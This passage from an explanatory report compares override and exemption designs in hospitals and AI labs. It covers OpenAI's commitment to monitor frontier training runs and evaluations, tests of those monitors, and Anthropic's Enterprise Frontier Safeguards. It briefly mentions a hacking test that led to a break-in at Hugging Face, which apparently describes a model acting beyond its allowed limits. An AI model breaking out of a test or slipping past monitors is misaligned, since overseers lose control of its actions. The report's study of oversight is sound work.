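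In most hospitals, a doctor can dismiss a drug alert and the order goes ahead. At OpenAI, an unresolved alert stops the work, so overloaded staff will cause delays rather than missed warnings. But frequent false alarms could pressure teams to clear alerts quickly, particularly when a pause interrupts an expensive training run. To find out whether that happens, OpenAI could have someone outside the project review a sample of dismissed alerts.

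By October OpenAI had also removed most of the discretion over what to monitor. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) commits the company to monitoring every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. If the company keeps to this, nothing in that group will be exempt from monitoring, so exemptions cannot cluster there. Under this commitment, the hacking test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face would have had a monitor even with its filters off.

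Because the commitment depends on the model's capability rather than the danger of the task, a somewhat weaker model with an unusually risky assignment could fall outside it. Full coverage also doesn't guarantee detection, so OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. These checks can measure what the monitors catch, but not how many harmful actions the monitoring has prevented.

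The repairs took computing power and delayed training. SecurityWeek describes the computing power needed for the monitoring as substantial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research environments and widened its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. A laboratory under more commercial pressure might decide to leave monitoring off its most expensive runs, which are also the most likely to produce a dangerous model.

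OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since argued for a further safeguard against that: laboratories should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If the documents listed every safeguard that was off and what replaced it, a laboratory would have to explain a missing monitor before continuing the run. OpenAI treats the full version, a rigorous argument like those used in aviation, as an aspiration.

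### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are meant to make a common exemption unnecessary. Many banks, hospitals and law firms cannot easily let another company store their data, so they want zero data retention, under which Anthropic keeps no record of their requests. That removes much of the monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, and that nobody can connect the parts if the data are deleted after each request.

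Under the new system, the exemption no longer removes the monitoring. The records stay in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated programs check a rolling window of activity for patterns such as attempts to develop a cyberattack or signs of a stolen password, and warn the customer's security team if they find one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations.

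The design's weak point is that the warning goes to the customer. A bank has every reason to act if a thief is using its account or an agent has entered the wrong database. It has much less reason to report misuse by its own managers, and a criminal company would ignore the warning. The design therefore protects best against threats to the customer, while protection against misuse by the customer depends on how well Anthropic vetted them and on any filters that are still on.

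Anthropic granted the exemption before the substitute was ready. It announced the substitute at the start of September 2026 and gave eligible customers zero data retention on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in the meantime. The public beta followed in late November. The interim exemption kept the older safeguards, which screened each request separately, but ended the search for patterns across requests. Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 because it considered separate screening insufficient.

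The interim arrangement is defensible because it probably added little risk for most customers. Fable models keep their cybersecurity and biological filters, and many of the customers are large regulated companies with their own security teams. The missing monitoring mattered more for the cybersecurity customers who combined a similar exemption with weaker filters.

Anthropic now uses the system to keep two exemptions from combining. According to Anthropic, customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, can apply for weaker cybersecurity filters only if they have Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. They must also attest that they have security controls suited to the level of access they want. This is a stronger form of the Texas rule, because Anthropic waives one control only if another is on. Anthropic has not published how many threats the system has caught or how often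 customers act on its warnings.

### The designs compared

Only the near-hard stop has been tested in a randomised trial, which measured prescribing but not injuries. The evidence for the other designs ranges from comparisons of hospitals to the laboratories' own accounts.

| Design | Cause it acts on | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-hard stop | Overriding takes almost no effort | Delays for patients who need the drug | Strong for prescribing, unknown for patients' health |
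| Severity tiers | Serious warnings get lost among minor ones | Staff ignore whatever is in the lowest tier | Moderate, from a comparison of two hospitals |
| Changed alarm settings and training | Too many alarms that don't matter | A higher limit or longer delay may miss a real problem | Weak and mixed, from before-and-after studies |
| Required reasons | Nobody learns why staff override | Staff time | Weak, since clinicians kept about a third of their promises to monitor |
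| Break-glass access | Emergencies cannot wait for approval | Someone has to review the log | Observed, including a case where review became impossible |
| Separate exemptions | One waiver removes several controls | More applications | Argued, with no outcome data |
| Compensating controls | Exempt work loses all of a control's protection | Building and testing the substitute | Depends on the substitute, and promises often fail |
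| Verified isolation and live monitoring of AI tests | Filters would spoil the measurement | Engineering time and interrupted tests | No published results in operation |
| Monitoring of every frontier training run and evaluation | Staff choose which work to leave unmonitored | Computing power and pauses | Company tests and audits, no measured fall in harm |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customers cannot share their data | Storage fees and reliance on the customer to act | No outcome data |
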